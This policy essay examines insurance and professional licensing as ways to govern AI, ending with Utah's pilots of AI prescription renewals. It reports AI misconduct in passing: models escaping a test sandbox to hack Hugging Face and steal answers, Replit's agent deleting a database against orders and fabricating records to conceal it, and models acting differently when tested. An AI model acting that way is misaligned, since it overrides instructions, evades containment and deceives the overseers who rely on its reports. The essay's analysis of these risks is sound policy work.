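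Most American nuclear utilities were local monopolies, so members of the nuclear mutual could inspect one another's plants without helping a competitor. An AI mutual would lack this advantage, because AI developers compete for the same customers and each would worry about showing its methods to the others. But they share an interest in avoiding an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. A mutual with its own inspectors, bound to confidentiality, seems more realistic than inspection by competitors.

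For the layered backstop, CSIS cites Trout and colleagues, who suggest about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only above that, so developers and insurers would lose their own money first. CSIS prefers this to the terrorism insurance scheme, which works partly as a subsidy and may have made insurers less careful. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for data on losses before settling the details.

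CSIS also warns that the nuclear comparison has limits. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors, all in known places, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This difference is a serious problem for a fund that must pay claims against everyone who uses AI, but less of one for Weil and Trout's proposal, which would require a handful of developers to carry insurance.

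Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. A trustee holds investors' money in safe assets. If the defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses; otherwise, investors get it back with interest. On a $1 billion bond with a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster, they would want at least $10 million a year on top of ordinary interest. Trout and colleagues list such bonds as an option for the largest risks. The bonds could help pay victims and would put a public price on the risk, but they would do little directly to make developers safer because investors don't usually carry out inspections.

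Both the bonds and a federal backstop need a clear definition of an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of losses. They did not settle until January 2024.

### Will premiums reward safety?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers, like cyber insurers before them, to set premiums by a company's size and industry, so a company's spending on safety would not lower its premium. They acknowledge that many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than attacks, but they think the technology changes too fast for this to help outside narrow, settled uses. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, so insurers have fewer chances to build expertise in one place. They want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests now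 instead of waiting for insurers.

Insurers could require companies to have access controls on their AI systems without knowing much about AI. In a 2025 IBM study, 97 percent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system had no such controls. This doesn't show that the controls would have prevented the breaches, since many companies that weren't breached may have lacked them too.

Trout's main reply is that insurers can test an AI system cheaply before they cover it. An insurer can pay people to attack a chatbot thousands of times, whereas nobody could melt down a working reactor to measure the risk of an accident. Insurers also know what a copyright lawsuit or a public scandal costs. They could require every customer to meet a safety standard, which would raise the minimum level of safety even if they could not tell safe customers from very safe ones.

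Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than it seems, because they are predicting what ordinary insurers will do, while Trout is mostly arguing for an insurer that does not yet exist and agrees that it needs government help. The evidence so far favours Schwarcz and Wolff on the ordinary market. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, whose members insure through Lloyd's of London, found that insurers collect little information about how customers use AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, yet in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing AI agents. The prediction is not true of every insurer, since Munich Re and AIUC test systems before covering them, but their policies are a small part of the market.

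Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about the supply of insurance. They think fears that AI is uninsurable will prove exaggerated, because existing policies cover much of the risk and AI-specific cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right, but American cyber insurance became a $16.5 billion business without making its customers much more secure.

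### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Losses from generative AI vary widely. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a refund policy its chatbot invented, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a faked video of its executives. An insurer can't calculate a sensible average from a few cases like these. Companies also have little reason to publicise their failures, so the known incidents are probably not typical.

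Doctors and insurers once solved a similar problem. After malpractice cover became more expensive in the 1970s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists and insurers began to pool confidential claims and study what had gone wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say many people regard the project as a major cause. Old claims stayed useful because human bodies don't change from year to year. Pooled claims about AI would go out of date much sooner, because the length of task that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months.

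Trout's tests could fill much of this gap for faulty advice, because an insurer can ask a medical chatbot thousands of questions and count the dangerous answers. Testing helps less with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and asking a chatbot questions cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe that requires several unusual failures at once.

### One failure, thousands of claims

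Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. This concentration matters more to an insurer than the average size of a claim.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, its payouts will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If every customer relies on the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money in reserve.

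Insurers can limit their losses from failures that affect many customers at once by counting how many customers use each model, or by capping what they pay for any one failure. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. But if insurers exclude shared failures, nobody outside the developers has a financial reason to prevent them. Making the developer insure against them, as Weil and Trout propose, would put the duty on the company best able to fix the fault.

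### Who caused the harm?

Liability insurance pays only if somebody can show that the customer is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the test answers, according to Hugging Face's account in Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Without such an admission, tracing an attack to a particular model could be much harder.

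Even when the cause of a loss is known, it may be unclear who should pay. CSIS points out that if a cyber policy defines a "user" as an employee or contractor, it may not cover harm caused by a rogue AI agent. Many legal scholars think AI systems are so opaque that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, and conclude that companies selling AI should pay regardless of fault. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that this reasoning ignores how wider liability would affect the insurance it depends on. Trout favours liability without fault for catastrophes, citing the success of laws that made employers pay for workplace injuries.

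That rule would end disputes about whether the developer was careless, but the two sides could still dispute whether its model made a difference. If a terrorist used a chatbot as well as textbooks to make a weapon, a court would have to decide how much the chatbot had helped. Many simpler cases would be easier to settle if developers and their customers had to keep records of what AI agents do.

### Why would a developer buy it?

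A developer gains little by insuring against losses that would bankrupt it anyway, so Weil and Trout both want the law to require cover. But that requirement wouldn't oblige insurers to sell it. If Congress demanded $10 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $300 million, Congress would have to stop the developers from operating or lower the requirement.

Weil argues that if a developer can't afford the premium for its practices, the system is working as intended by discouraging those practices. This is reasonable when the premium is high because the risk is high, but less convincing when insurers won't offer cover at any price because they have too little capital or don't understand the technology. Congress faced a shortage of nuclear cover in 1957 and responded by limiting the industry's liability. AI developers could ask for a similar limit, which would be bad policy if it was low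 and insurers had no power to inspect the developers.

The minimum coverage could instead start near the amount insurers already sell and rise each year, with the industry's shared fund covering the next layer of losses. This would do little at first to deter catastrophes, but it would put inspectors inside AI companies and give insurers time to learn.

### Which harms insurance could reach

Insurance works best for frequent, limited harms such as faulty advice. It can work almost as well for harm caused by an agent that acts against instructions. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a customer's database after being told to make no changes, and invented about 4,000 records to hide the damage. Insurers can put a price on a lost database and require backups and limits on what an agent may delete.

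Misuse is harder for insurers to deal with. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control crimes committed with AI, and say that insurance can't replace law enforcement. An insurer could still require a developer to test its safeguards or protect its model's weights from theft, but only if the developer would be liable when the safeguards or security failed.

Private insurers could share the cost of disasters up to tens of billions of dollars. For larger disasters, they could still carry out inspections and handle claims, but the government would have to provide most of the money. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. No policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. Insurance would also do little for people who lose their jobs to AI, since usually nobody is legally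 liable to them.

### Do ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes?

Weil argues that insurers can reduce extreme risks without pricing them correctly, because protecting a model from theft, containing it during tests and monitoring agents would prevent ordinary losses as well as catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because a model that escapes a test to steal answers gets past the same kind of barrier that would have to contain a much more dangerous model.

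However, most of the expensive losses so far have been of other kinds. The largest that CSIS lists is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS also mentions a $110 million defamation claim against Google over false statements in its AI search results. An insurer worried about such cases would tell developers to license their training material and check facts about named people, but neither precaution would help contain a dangerous model. The break-ins of summer 2026 caused little lasting damage, so they would have a small effect on a premium based on past claims.

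Some dangerous abilities may cause no ordinary losses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might answer millions of harmless questions without leading to an insurance claim. An insurer that covered only ordinary losses would have no financial reason to look for that ability.

Even when a precaution reduces both kinds of risk, an insurer may require too little of it. Suppose better containment would cost a developer $100 million a year, and would save $60 million in insured losses and $500 million in expected losses from a catastrophe that nobody has insured. Society would benefit, but the insurer would save only $60 million, so it would have no reason to pay for the change. If it demanded the change anyway, the developer could look for a less demanding insurer. Security and containment do reduce both kinds of risk, as Weil argues, but ordinary insurers would still require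 too little of both. Catastrophic risk needs its own insurer, as Trout proposes, or a rule that requires the precautions directly.

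## Should the people who build AI be licensed like doctors and engineers?

Certification and insurance put pressure on companies, while a professional licence puts it on individuals, who can lose the right to do their job if they do it badly. More than 21 percent of American workers hold an occupational licence, according to the Archbridge Institute's *Book Review*, but nobody needs one to build an AI system. In 2023 the barrister Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, argued in the Law Gazette that the public would never accept an unlicensed surgeon, yet it lets people with no professional regulator design systems that diagnose cancer.

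### How a licensed profession works

A licensing law reserves certain work for licence-holders and sets up a board to decide who qualifies. In the United States, a state board licenses doctors only after they have graduated from medical school, passed a three-step national examination and trained in a hospital for at least a year.

Members of a profession also share a body of practice. Psychiatrists, for example, diagnose patients with a manual called the DSM. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) describes how thousands of experts spent six years preparing the manual by reviewing the research, testing proposed standards in the field and inviting public criticism.

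Professional duties can override an employer's orders. The American Medical Association forbids doctors from assisting in torture, whoever they work for. A hospital can't make its doctors see twice as many patients a day if that would mean negligent care.

When somebody complains about a licence-holder, the board can investigate and then order more training, restrict the person's work, or suspend or revoke the licence. Most board members belong to the profession they regulate.

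A victim can also sue for malpractice, where courts apply an unusual test. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry has been careless. In a malpractice case, the jury may decide only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice, as Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice*. According to Mondaq's *Navigating the AI Revolution*, architects and engineers can often meet this test by following accepted practice, even when safer technology was available. The rule protects competent professionals from juries that would judge them by a bad result, but how well it protects the public depends on how safe the customary practice is.

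American courts have almost always refused to hold software developers to a professional standard of care, as Tobey notes in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*. One reason is that developers have no licensing law and no enforceable code of conduct.

### Sharma's proposal

Sharma wants the federal government to give them both. Her main example of what goes wrong without them is the rush of AI tools for COVID-19. Within months, developers had produced hundreds of systems to diagnose patients or predict how the disease would progress. One review examined 62 models that used chest scans and found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals had already started using such tools. Some developers had built, tested and deployed theirs within four weeks. Sharma blames basic errors in training and testing, which would count as malpractice in a licensed profession.

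Under Sharma's plan, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not, just as a scientist studying a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine. A federal board would decide harder cases, such as whether a person who only collects training data or tests a finished model is doing AI engineering. The board and professional associations would write the technical and ethical standards. Sharma would include members of the public on the board and suggests having as many non-practising members as practising ones.

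Turner and Goodman offer a neater definition for Britain, borrowed from financial regulation, that covers people by what they do rather than by job title. They would regulate any "individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", including paid staff at a non-profit. Both proposals would exempt a volunteer who publishes a dangerous model for free.

The licence is also meant to help engineers resist pressure from their employers. If a manager told an engineer to skip a safety check so that a product could go out on Friday, the engineer could reply that doing so would put their licence at risk. Any replacement the company found would have to follow the same standard. The company would probably also be paying for the engineer's malpractice insurance, which would give it another reason not to ask. Sharma applies this to bigger decisions too, arguing that if the profession prohibited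 publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers do it.

This is the most useful thing a licence could add to the work of outside verifiers and insurers, who may not hear about a skipped test for months. But it depends on precise standards. A rule that named the required tests would settle an engineer's argument about whether a model needs another two weeks of testing, while "do no harm" would be little help.

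### Is there enough to put in the rulebook?

Critics say enforceable standards for AI engineers can't be written because building AI is an art with no blueprint. Sharma answers that doctors, lawyers and accountants say much the same about their own work. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and surgeons change their plans when they find something unexpected. These professions still have enforceable standards, which began as crude bans on the worst practices and became more detailed over time.

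*Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, points out that AI already has material for a first set of rules. Some people build models without understanding the statistics involved. Developers have methods for finding bias in training data and for "red-teaming", or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Where experts still disagree, malpractice law would allow an engineer to follow any respectable school of thought.

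Her answer works well for errors like those in the COVID-19 tools, but less well for catastrophic risk. Doctors may not know why a drug works, but trials on thousands of patients can show them that it works. AI developers have no comparable test for rare disasters, so their rulebook would lack a pass mark, as outside verifiers do.

Choi doubts that AI development is a profession for almost the opposite reason. Choi argues that the law should treat an occupation as a profession when its members must rely on subjective judgement, their judgements carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society can't do without the service. Choi finds that AI developers use their judgement mainly at the start, when they choose a learning method, its settings and the training data, and that even then they often reuse other people's choices. Experts may come to agree on how to do much of this work, in which case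 ordinary negligence law would be enough.

For now, Choi prefers strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and a review in Jotwell agrees. Trout also favours it for catastrophes. One of Choi's reasons was that society did not yet depend on AI. That is less true now that hundreds of millions of people use it every week. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would push engineers to agree on standards.

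A malpractice standard could also make the law more lenient. Only a few companies build frontier models, so their habits would largely determine what counts as customary practice. If all of them tested new models for one week, an engineer who did the same would probably have met the standard, even if a month was plainly needed. Licensing would do less damage if the company stayed fully liable under ordinary rules and the professional standard protected only the individual engineer.

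### What licensing does to prices, jobs and quality

Economists have good evidence about the economic effects of licensing because American states license different jobs. *The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020) reports that only 21 of the 50 states required a licence for opticians. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared workers in the same occupation across states with different rules. According to Clement, an early version of that paper found that licensing raised wages by about 15 percent and reduced employment by 29 percent.

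When licensing added $10 to a price, customers valued the improvement in quality at about $8. Workers lost even more, because of the time and money they spent qualifying. Kleiner and Soltas estimate the total loss at 12 percent of the benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation. The higher pay isn't limited to the United States. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones.

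These figures should be applied to AI with care. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so comparing states reveals little about the professions Sharma wants to copy. The comparison also measures quality by what customers will pay, which leaves out any benefit to bystanders, and much of the case for licensing AI engineers is about protecting people who never bought the product.

Studies that measure quality directly have mixed results. *Appendix C*, a table from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists a positive effect for real estate brokers but none for teachers, dentists or nurse practitioners. After Houston stopped licensing Uber drivers, new drivers drove as safely as the licensed ones and got equally good ratings, according to CLEAR's *Research*. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, concludes that the evidence does not support the usual claim that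 licensing keeps out bad providers.

That conclusion is fair for drivers but harder to extend to surgeons. The nurse-practitioner study, for example, examined the effects of states relaxing the rules for people who already had advanced training, and no modern state has tried letting untrained people perform surgery.

The history of medicine suggests that training requirements can matter a lot when standards are very low. In the mid-nineteenth century, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and even educated surgeons kept using instruments they had dropped. After a critical report on medical education in 1910, almost half of American medical schools closed or merged. The reforms also restricted competition, and the closures disproportionately affected schools for women and Black students. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing* (2026) similarly concludes that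 some regulation of doctors seems justified today, but that the profession has also used it to limit supply.

Sharma expects licensing to help small AI companies, because an engineer who left a large employer could show investors a recognised qualification. But AI engineers already leave large companies and raise money without a licence. If companies had to hire licensed engineers and there were too few, start-ups would probably suffer more than large companies, which could outbid them.

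### Boards that protect their own members

Licensing keeps dangerous people out of a profession only if boards are willing to revoke licences. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who watched licensing boards at work in Tennessee, found that they often weren't. Boards have few resources for finding misconduct and frequently protect the careers of "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers", a phrase from Allensworth's book quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*.

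Cato Institute's *Book Review* retells some of the cases. One doctor sold controlled drugs from his home and committed fraud. The medical board suspended him and later returned his licence. A nurse prescribed a patient so many drugs that he would have had to take 51 pills a day, and the nursing board decided not to discipline her.

Allensworth thinks boards are lenient because of how they are set up. The members are busy practitioners who sympathise with a colleague in trouble and have little guidance on penalties. They know their profession but are "not expert in regulation", as Allensworth put it in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025).

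The same boards can be strict with outsiders. Tennessee's board for alarm installers decided that a man selling face-recognition software to schools and hospitals needed an installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, and his competitors caught up in the meantime. An AI board with the power to define "AI engineering" could stop harmless businesses in the same way.

Sharma acknowledges most of this. She would fund the board properly, make its disciplinary process more open and let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. Britain's experience offers some support for separating enforcement from standard-setting. After a series of medical scandals, it moved doctors' disciplinary cases to a separate tribunal, and British authorities now seem more willing than American boards to remove doctors for serious misconduct.

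Separation would be especially important for AI. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a colleague's work are employees of one of a few companies, used to be, or may want to be. They might hesitate to punish a future employer's staff, or be too quick to punish a competitor's.

### Testing people as aviation tests pilots

Medicine may also be the wrong profession to copy. Murray Feldstein, who has been both a doctor and a pilot, thinks aviation handles licences better. He and Graboyes compare the two systems in *Depoliticizing Healthcare Licensure* (2021), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center.

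American pilots must meet published, objective standards of knowledge and skill, and there is no limit on how many people can qualify. Pilots train in separate modules and move on when they have mastered each one, while medical students mostly train for a fixed number of years and learn varying amounts. Pilots must also pass regular tests to keep flying. Doctors can renew their licences without showing that they are still competent, although many take voluntary tests for their specialist qualifications.

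Pilot licensing probably doesn't account for all of aviation's safety record, since airlines have also spent decades automating flight and adding fail-safe mechanisms. But regular testing is attractive for AI because knowledge in the field goes out of date quickly. An engineer who qualified in 2020 could not have studied today's models in training. Separate certificates would also suit the work better than one general licence, since protecting a model's weights from thieves takes different skills from selecting training data.

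It is hard to decide what a licensing exam for AI engineers should test. An examiner can check whether a pilot can land safely after an engine failure. For an AI engineer, an examiner could plant a known fault, such as test answers hidden in the training data or a model trained to misbehave when given a certain phrase, and see whether the candidate finds it. Such tests would be a good check of basic competence, but they could cover only the faults that examiners already know how to create, and the worst failures may be ones that nobody has thought of.

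### Large teams, foreign models and code written by AI

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, sees the appeal of Sharma's idea but says it "never seemed feasible", and he is not sure it is feasible now. People have argued for decades about licensing software engineers. Readers of Schneier's post suggested that licensing would be even harder for AI, because practice changes too quickly for an examination to keep up and anyone can download a model made abroad by people with no licence.

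The border problem can be partly solved. A country could require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold there, wherever its makers live. If the United States did this, any company that wanted American customers would have to comply. The requirement would do nothing about free models that people download and run on their own computers.

A more basic difficulty is that large teams build AI models. Professional discipline works best when particular people cause much of the harm. In Illinois, for instance, the 2.4 percent of doctors with two or more paid malpractice claims accounted for 53 percent of the money paid out. A harmful AI model is more likely to result from many people's decisions. One group collects the data, others train the model, test it and design the safeguards, and executives choose the release date. Each person may do their job competently without anyone checking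 whether the parts are safe together.

AI systems also now write a growing share of the code. If only a licensed person may write it, the law would either forbid a common way of working or require engineers to pretend that they had written code they had barely read. It makes more sense to attach responsibility to whoever approves the work. (Whether an AI system could hold a licence itself is a separate question.)

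One of Schneier's readers thought that the Hippocratic oath suits people who use AI on behalf of a client better than it suits a company's developers. This seems right, because a doctor owes loyalty to a patient, while a developer adjusting a model's training may affect millions of people and never meet them.

### The engineer's seal

Structural engineering deals with these conditions better than medicine does. Engineers work in large teams for paying clients, and the people in danger are mostly strangers who will later use the building. The profession has one licensed engineer put a seal on the final design and take responsibility for all of it.

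In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. According to Sharma, an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held that the engineer whose seal is on the design is responsible for every part of the structure.

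Sharma would apply the same rule to AI. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all the work behind it, from collecting the data to red-teaming. This would solve the problem of a team in which nobody answers for the whole product. It would also work for code written by AI, since a seal covers the work no matter who drafted it. And a company would need only a few licensed people, so the shortages that Kleiner and Soltas found would matter less.

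The comparison with engineers is weaker because an AI model is harder to check. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam and compare it with what the steel can bear, and a second engineer can check the calculation. No one can inspect a model's weights and work out everything it will do. A person who had to guarantee that a frontier model was safe would be guessing, and the company might value the guarantee mainly because it gave the public someone to blame.

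It would be more honest to have the engineer's seal certify something narrower. The signer could confirm that the company had run the tests it promised, reported the results accurately, protected the model's weights and fixed the faults it said it had fixed. An engineer inside the company can check all of these, and a licensing board could fairly revoke the licence of anyone who signed a false statement. The signer would need access to every team's records and protection against dismissal for refusing to sign.

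A structural engineer's refusal to seal drawings matters because the city usually won't let construction begin without the seal. An AI company could ignore its engineer's refusal and release the model unless the law required the engineer's signature first. At a minimum, the law could require the company to tell the government that its engineer had refused to sign, and why.

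## Can an AI system hold a professional licence?

An engineer who puts their seal on an AI system stakes their career on what it does. Some doctors and lawyers favour licensing the system itself. A medical AI would sit exams, work under supervision, practise within set limits and answer to a board that could suspend it. Utah has come closest to trying this by testing software that decides whether patients should stay on their medicines, but the software has no licence and a doctor's name still goes on every prescription.

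### Device or practitioner?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical equipment in the United States, treats medical AI as a kind of device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. A tool that flags suspicious spots on a lung scan has one job and one manufacturer, and the FDA can judge it on a fixed set of scans.

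A language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation, so no single test covers what it does. Its performance can also drift after release. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Bressman is a fellow, adds that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it for medicine and others may supply plug-ins, so it is unclear which of them should answer to the regulator.

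Doctors present a similar difficulty. Nobody can test a medical graduate on every patient they will ever meet, so licensing boards test a sample of what doctors need to know, require a period of supervised work and keep the power to withdraw permission later. Bressman and colleagues would do the same with AI, in five stages:

1. The AI passes national exams that test each skill it will use.
2. It works under supervision in an accredited hospital, as a newly qualified doctor does during residency.
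3. It receives a licence that lists what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital then chooses which of those tasks to allow and can switch the system off.
4. Every year the AI repeats an updated set of tests, and a board reviews its results with patients.
5. The board investigates complaints. It can put the system on probation, demand a software fix, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public list of disciplined models.

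Ideally, a new federal board would run all this. The FDA could keep its role in testing systems before release, so developers wouldn't need approval from 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026 and added detail to parts of it. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the national medical exam, plus any relevant specialist exams. The licence would last a year or two. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states.

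Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. A licensed AI might at first take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. He argues that AI can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors if it only helps existing ones work faster. He thinks some systems must eventually handle routine care with little or no supervision, so he wants to license them rather than only requiring a doctor to approve everything.

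JAMA Internal Medicine published the article by Bressman and colleagues in November 2025 alongside a more reserved editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. In the editorial, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the scheme a "clever thought experiment" and pointed to the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for the AI and of finding regulators with enough expertise.

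### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other state agencies to set aside particular rules for a company for up to a year at a time, to learn whether the rules need changing. In October 2025 it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors. The service opened in January 2026.

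Doctronic's software can renew a clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label on the medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs includes no controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the signed text despite its title, reduces human review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

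The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending it immediately. Its members argued that each renewal requires a new clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose or may have developed a side effect. They added that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

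The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The department was right that patients faced little extra risk at that stage. But the board was mainly worried about later phases, in which doctors would no longer check everything, and the pilot's safety under full review is little evidence of how safe those phases would be.

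Results for the first five months came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. One or the other approved 97 percent of the recommendations. Doctors considered 31 percent of the software's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

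The review method behind the 97 percent figure favoured the software. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first did not agree with the software, so the second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent evaluation, and its officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is fairer because doctors often disagree about such decisions.

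It still doesn't establish safety. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board that evaluators should also check whether the software misses clinically important problems. Two doctors who see only the information the software collected may both overlook a problem it didn't ask about.

About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's own analyses rated none of the disagreements between its software and its doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk", but outside testers had found possible weaknesses in how the system handled users who tried to trick it. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase.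 Its first term ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it issue new ones. Adults with acne can use an app made by Nolla Health to send photos of their face and answer set questions, and its software chooses a cream or other topical treatment from a short approved list. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

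ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces doctors' review of AI prescriptions in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The pilot is due to end in October 2027.

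The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter conditions for pilots of this kind. In the first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription. The software can advance only if doctors agree with it at least 95 percent of the time and it has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases.

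A first prescription demands more of the software than a renewal, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. But the wrong acne cream usually does less damage than the wrong blood thinner. Utah is giving software more independence where mistakes matter less, which seems a sensible way to widen what an AI may do. However, success with acne will be weak evidence that the software can handle riskier treatments.

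### What does passing an exam show?

A medical exam tests only a small part of a doctor's work, but it is still useful because people who pass it usually have other abilities it doesn't test. They notice that a patient looks much worse than the notes suggest, and they usually realise when a case is beyond them. An AI can answer the exam questions without having either ability. Language models have been passing medical licensing exams since 2023, so the exam in Bergman's proposal would probably keep few of them out.

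The scheme's supporters rely on more than the exam. Bergman wants every hospital to test an AI on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over, and cites as proof a widely sold system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The supervised period should reveal failures that the exam missed.

Utah has already adjusted its supervised period for this reason. At first, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 cases in total. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and it has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The old rule made sense only if software that handled blood-pressure pills well would also handle antidepressants well, which is reasonable to expect of a doctor but not of software.

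Even 250 cases can't reveal rare errors. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in 1.2 percent of renewals. The chance that 250 renewals contain no such mistake is:

(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

A perfect record over 250 cases therefore gives good reason to think that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent, but not that it is much lower. For Nolla's first 100 patients, the equivalent figure is about 3 percent. If a system renewed a million prescriptions a year and made a dangerous error in 1 percent of them, it would make 10,000 such errors a year.

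Checking a sample of renewals afterwards helps less than it may appear to. If the software handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten dangerous mistakes, doctors who checked a random 10 percent would have a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. Checking 5 percent would lower the chance to 40 percent. The doctors would also have to recognise the mistake, and the American College of Physicians warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. Patients and pharmacists could report some of the mistakes that doctors miss.

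New doctors also treat patients after limited supervision, and nobody can prove that their error rates are very low. But each doctor sees a few thousand patients a year, while an AI system could see a million.

### One model, many patients

A doctor who misunderstands how two drugs interact may harm several patients before a colleague notices. A widely used model with the same error can repeat it on the same day in every clinic that uses it. Insurers face this problem when all their customers rely on one model, and a licensing board would face it too. A board should give as much weight to the number of patients a model treats as to the kind of task it performs. None of the five stages limits that number, though a board could let it grow gradually.

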